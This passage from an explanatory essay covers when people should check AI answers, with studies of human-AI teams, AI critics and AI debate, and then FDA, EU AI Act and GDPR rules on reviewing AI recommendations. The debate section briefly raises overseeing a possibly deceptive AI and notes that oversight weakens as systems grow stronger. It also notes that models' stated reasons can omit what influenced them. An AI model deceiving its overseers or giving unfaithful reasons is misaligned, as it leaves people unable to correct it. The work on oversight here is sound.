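| Exam problems, full reasoning trace | 46% | 25% | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| Exam problems, answer only | 46% | 40% | 53% | 82% | 96% |

The value of checking depends heavily on whether the user can find the right answer. A clerk who doubts a delivery date and opens the delivery record will nearly always end up with the right date, even if the doubt was mistaken. With *h* = 1, checking can't lower accuracy, and the only drawback is the time it takes. The delegators' argument is strongest when the user has only their own opinion to rely on. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, for instance, people who changed the model's answers made them slightly worse on average.

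The formula assumes the user is equally likely to find the right answer whether the AI was right or wrong, although the questions the AI gets wrong may also be harder for people. It also treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but a better AI may make mistakes that are harder to see, and its users may look less carefully. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of the planted errors when the rating was off by four points, but only 29% when it was off by two. They also rarely changed their own ratings, so noticing a bad output didn't necessarily lead to a correction.

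On a yes-or-no question, a user who rejects one answer chooses the other. Rejecting a wrong answer therefore always corrects it, and rejecting a right answer always introduces an error, so the break-even point depends only on *d*/*f*. In the example, it would be 83%.

### What accuracy leaves out

Some errors also do more harm than others. At 95% accuracy, the user in the example makes about two and a half times as many right answers wrong as they correct wrong ones. Checking would still be worthwhile if each AI error they corrected did more than two and a half times as much harm as each error they introduced. Sending £40 to someone who returned a kettle a day late is a small loss to the shop, but refusing a customer whose kettle scalded a child could be a serious one.

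Checking can also teach a trainee the refund rules, which may limit the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. And somebody has to be responsible for the decision, because a customer who disputes a letter needs to reach a person who can change it.

For questions of preference, *p* may be undefined until the user says what they want. A couple who turn down a suggested holiday because it doesn't appeal to them may have misjudged how much they would enjoy it. But they haven't rejected a right answer, because having more information about hotels doesn't make the AI's choice correct.

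### People and AI together against the better of the two

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, compared checking the AI's answers with accepting them. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. An early ChatGPT model had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants knew that it was right most of the time and could question it as much as they liked.

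Participants were right 55% of the time before they consulted the model and 71% afterwards. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's original answer.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported a more hopeful result, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that many participants simply answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That works as long as people know things the model doesn't, which becomes less common as models improve.

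*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest comparison, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23).

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
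|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| Deciding between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |

The second and third rows support the delegators. In one of the experiments, people alone identified fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In another with the same design but using pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

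These averages come mostly from one way of working, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The gain in creative work is tentative because it rests on only 34 of the 370 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was significant. That difference makes sense if people contribute the idea and leave routine parts to the AI, so neither has to redo the other's work.

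The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and it advised researchers to shift their attention elsewhere. That advice seems too sweeping. An analysis that records only whether an explanation was present groups highlighted words with a route through a maze, and the resulting average can hide the effect of useful explanations.

A successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), and the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from just 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight outliers reduces the loss to −0.20. The agents may have made mistakes, and the researchers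 checked only 30 papers at each stage.

In the newer analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained itself. Agreeing more often with a better AI would also have raised their scores, so this doesn't show that explanations helped them catch errors. Splitting the task between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these patterns are exploratory and don't establish causes.

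### Sending people the doubtful cases

One way to split the work is to let the AI judge the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the chatbot Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence many times, and its confidence was the share of its verdicts that agreed. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people.

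However, on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation led them to rely too much on the AI.

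This is a good answer to the claim that users should always defer to a better AI. Whether to defer on a particular answer depends on how likely the AI is to be right about that answer, and an AI with high average accuracy can still do poorly on a recognizable group of cases. But the people's verdicts were majority votes among several raters, whereas a chatbot's user is usually alone. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off from those that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on a new set. And as people got better with practice, the quotations stopped helping, and displays that included the AI's opinion became harmful.

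### AI critics

Another model can also do some of the checking. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticize code written by ChatGPT. Paid programmers added subtle bugs to the code and recorded them. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the training rewarded the kinds of critique they rated highly.

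CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs (a higher *d* in the formula) than programmers who reviewed the code themselves, although those programmers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques contained more real bugs and more invented ones. When programmers started from CriticGPT's draft, they often deleted some of its comments. Their reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer invented ones (a lower *f*).

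More recent AI critics can find things that specialists miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One scientist credited an AI reviewer with spotting numbers in the wrong order, which had given a physiologically impossible result. Another noted that only an AI reviewer had questioned two conflicting descriptions of how a device was sealed. Both mistakes were visible in the papers themselves, and these individual comments don't show how often AI reviewers are right.

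To find the wrong delivery date in the shop's letter, a critic would need separate evidence, such as the courier's own record.

### Two models arguing before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge decides between them. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. Experiments usually compare this setup with a single AI adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time.

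Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, citing sources, and judges could question both. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after they consulted a single adviser. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with the adviser and 8.6% of debate sessions. Sceptics were also more accurate after a debate than after talking to an adviser, but that difference wasn't significant.

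Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it close to 50%. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 members, so the nine-point gap between them afterwards could easily be due to chance.

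Pooling judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined them into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

Neither study shows that judging a debate is better than accepting a chatbot's answer, because few people would use a chatbot that is wrong half the time. On the supersonic aircraft question and similar ones, Gemini 3 Flash was right 92.9% of the time before it saw any debate. People would have done far better to accept its answers than to judge the arguments themselves. Recchia and colleagues did compare the two approaches, using a simpler format in which half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Those participants scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for accepting the model's answer every time.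 The arguments helped when the model was wrong, but not overall.

Researchers developed debate to supervise a system that knows more than anyone but might be deceptive, so nobody could safely defer to it. That is a harder problem than choosing between chatbots. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues in which debate was the most successful of four tests of oversight, but all four became less successful as the supervised system got stronger. A weaker model isn't a dependable substitute for a human judge either. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

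### Checking the system instead of each answer

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that asking individuals to catch a system's mistakes can make matters worse. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require officials to have the final say, and others call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect. London police, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which led to more detention.

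Green's second argument is that requiring a person to approve each decision makes a faulty system seem safe enough to use, and shifts blame for its mistakes from the officials who chose it to frontline staff. His example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court required a list of warnings about the program and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it changes nothing, and that it has to influence sentences to improve them.

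Green wants a public agency to justify a system in writing before using it, with evidence that any human checks it relies on work, and to obtain public approval. If staff would have to override the system regularly, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He doesn't want to remove people and leave the decisions to software. The shop could do a modest version of this by testing the refund program on several hundred old complaints, then giving clerks a sample with planted errors. This would provide estimates of *p*, *d*, *f* and *h*, and show whether the clerks' approval improves the letters or only makes them look checked.

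The best reply to Green and to the delegators is that the person using a system often knows things that nobody has recorded. A customer may have phoned on day 29 to say that the kettle was broken, and only the clerk who took the call knows. An applicant knows whether they are applying for the first time or renewing. Making a model more capable won't give it these facts, so people's advantage here needn't shrink as Recchia and colleagues expect it to for general knowledge. Green accepts that fair decisions depend on individual circumstances, and he cites a study of a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

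But someone with local knowledge may still use it badly. The judges who overrode the release recommendations could also say they knew the defendants' circumstances, yet they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A better design might have people supply the facts they know instead of judging the whole answer. The shop's program could count the days itself but, before refusing a refund, check whether the clerk remembers the customer getting in touch before the 30 days ran out.

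## What the law requires users to be given

The shop can decide how much of the delivery record its clerks see, but more law applies when software recommends a drug or refuses someone credit. In American law, it matters whether a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that make or use high-risk systems, and EU data protection law lets people demand an explanation when software makes an important decision about them.

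### The American test for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. A December 2016 law exempts software that meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's judgement rather than replace it. Finally, it must be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

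This requirement is a condition for an exemption, not a general duty to explain. Software that doesn't meet it can still be sold, but as a medical device under FDA oversight. In effect, the law lets the doctor's review replace some of the FDA's, which makes sense only if doctors can and do carry out that review.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, describes what developers should show. It isn't binding, and developers can use other methods that make the same review possible. Two of its examples, one for cancer and one for depression, involve software that ranks approved treatments by analysing a database of clinical studies, but they differ in the evidence a doctor can look up. The FDA would exempt the cancer tool, which gives doctors the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study, and identifies the ones that best match the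 patient. The depression tool doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest matches, so it counts as a device.

In another example, a tool that suggests what to do after a mammogram doesn't meet the requirement, even though developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Doctors can't see which facts it took from the patient's record, whether the training cases resemble their own patients, or what most influenced the recommendation.

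The doctor also needs time to review the recommendation, so the exemption excludes software for urgent decisions. The FDA's reason is *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure. The National Law Review notes that the January revision mostly moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. This makes sense because a doctor with two minutes can't review a study, however clearly the software presents it.

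The test still concerns what the software makes possible rather than how doctors use it. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but it doesn't specify what share of wrong recommendations doctors should catch. A company could pass the test by giving doctors every study report, even if most doctors approved the top treatment without opening any.

### An AI-suggested dose

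Suppose a hospital tool built on a language model reads patients' records and suggests doses. The label for one drug recommends 5 mg a day per kilogram of body weight, or half that if the patient's kidney function score is below 30. A patient weighs 60 kg and scored 25 yesterday, so the right dose is 150 mg a day. But the model uses last month's score of 55 and suggests 300 mg.

The left column of the table lists what the FDA recommends telling the doctor. The other two illustrate how the tool might do this well or badly.

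| Information | Probably enough | Probably not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and patients | "For hospital doctors starting this drug in adults. Not for emergencies" | "Ask me about any medicine" |
| Inputs the tool needs | Weight and latest kidney score, with instructions on how to obtain them | "Uses the patient's record" |
| How developers built and tested it | The method, the kinds of patients in the data, and the results of clinical studies | "Trained on millions of medical documents" |
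| Facts about this patient, including gaps | "60 kg; kidney score 55, measured a month ago", with the rule from the label | "300 mg, based on weight and kidney function" |

A doctor who ordered yesterday's blood test could see from the last row that the tool had used an old result, and could correct it in seconds. With the vaguer version, the doctor would have to open the record and work out the dose from scratch.

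The tool might still fail the third criterion, because a single dose looks like an instruction. However, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples of software that can qualify include a tool whose advice follows a drug's current approved label. The dosing tool therefore has a reasonable chance of qualifying if the treatment isn't urgent. A tool that recommends an antidote for poisoning with digoxin, a heart drug, counts as a device because the decision is urgent and the output is too specific. So does an insulin calculator for people with diabetes, because the exemption covers only software for health professionals.

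None of the FDA's examples is a chatbot, and it is unclear how the test applies to an explanation that a language model writes after choosing a dose. The calculation "60 × 5 = 300" lets the doctor check the dose even if the model got 300 some other way. That would satisfy Fok and Weld, but the law requires the basis of the recommendation, and a calculation the model didn't use may not be its basis. Developers could avoid the problem by having the model find the weight and kidney score, then having an ordinary program apply the rule.

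A general chatbot would have trouble meeting the test, since its developers can't describe clinical studies for every question a doctor might ask. But the device rules depend on what a product is for, so they may not apply if a company doesn't offer its chatbot for medical use. A doctor who asks that chatbot for a dose may then get neither the evidence nor the FDA's oversight.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

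The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in some products that EU laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices. Three of the Act's articles most directly affect whether people can question the output.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to give the organizations that use a high-risk system instructions covering its accuracy, its limits and how to interpret its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people who oversee the system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 86, if an organization bases a decision on an Annex III system and the decision significantly harms someone's health, safety or rights, that person can ask for an explanation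 of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13 and 14 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore sell a recruitment tool in November 2027 and avoid these duties for years if it didn't significantly change the design.

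The date for Article 86 is less clear. The Omnibus doesn't postpone the article itself, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date hasn't changed. Formally, then, the right has existed since 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus does postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, and the exemption for existing systems also covers the organizations that use them. It seems unlikely that anyone could rely on Article 86 before December 2027, though a court might read the provisions differently.

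The dosing tool would probably be high-risk, as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, so the later date would apply. Its provider would have to tell the hospital how accurate it was and where it tended to fail, for instance with kidney patients. The doctor would have to be able to reject the 300 mg dose. The hospital could argue that nobody can interpret the dose properly without seeing which kidney score it rests on, but unlike the FDA's guidance, Articles 13 and 14 don't state this explicitly. However, a European provider of a high-risk system can't opt out of those articles, whereas an American company can skip the FDA's test by having its tool regulated as a device.

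The patient would get less than the doctor. Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and suggesting a dose isn't one of them, so the patient couldn't use the article to ask how the tool had influenced the prescription.

Article 14 is also open to Green's objection that people can't reliably do what oversight rules expect of them. Knowing about automation bias won't help a doctor who can't see that the kidney score is a month old.

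### A €10 phone contract

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives some people a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) set out what this right involves in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't afford it. The CJEU considered how much the firm that assessed her had to reveal.

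The firm had told CK that it gave certain facts about her equal weight. It had also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, though the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm hadn't explained enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided the firm had already complied. CK went back to court, and the Austrian judges asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

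The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. In researchers' terms, the explanation has to be faithful as well as understandable. The firm therefore had to explain how it had reached the unfavourable result, including why that result differed from the score it had sent her. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and clear enough for the person to use. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

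The explanation is meant to let people give their side and contest the decision. The GDPR also lets them check that the data about them are correct. It is less clear how CK could check the explanation itself. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed giving her the formula, the values it assigned to her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could test the firm's account. The CJEU didn't require this. If a company claims that information is a trade secret or contains other people's data, it must give that information to a data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. An authority with the formula could test the explanation, but CK might still have to trust it.

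This right covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company can't necessarily avoid it by leaving the final decision to someone else. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note on the case by the law firm Arthur Cox, an earlier ruling treated a credit score as a decision in itself when another company "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. It's unclear whether the same reasoning would apply to a doctor or recruiter who approves nearly everything an AI suggests.

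If a chatbot rejected the 58-year-old job applicant without human involvement, she could benefit from this ruling well before the AI Act's recruitment rules begin. The employer couldn't safely copy the chatbot's stated reason into a letter, because the reasons models give often omit factors that influenced their answers. Rerunning her application with only her age changed would produce the kind of comparison the CJEU suggested.

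### What reaches someone using a chatbot

Most of these protections depend on a person's role. The table sorts them by what they provide.

| Rule | Whom it helps | Disclosure | Explanation | Ability to verify | Power to contest or override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA test | Health professionals | Yes | Yes | Yes | They already make the decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organizations using high-risk systems | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
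| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing those systems | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain decisions | Partly | Yes | No | Not by itself |
| GDPR | People subject to automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Their own data | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 50 | People using chatbots or seeing AI-generated content | Yes | No | No | No |

Someone who asks a chatbot when applications close is in none of the first five groups, because the chatbot isn't acting as a high-risk system or making a decision about them. That leaves Article 50, which requires providers to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognize them. For systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, the deadline for adding these marks is 2 December 2026. Some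 details may change, because the European Commission has published draft guidelines on Article 50, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

A separate duty on training may give some help to people who use a chatbot at work, but the Omnibus weakened it. Employers originally had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

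None of these rules requires the chatbot to link to the agency's notice, show the line with the date or indicate how likely "Friday" is to be wrong. Lawmakers could require a source for every factual claim, but companies might comply by attaching links that don't support the claims. A useful rule would have to require that each source support its claim, and somebody would have to audit that.
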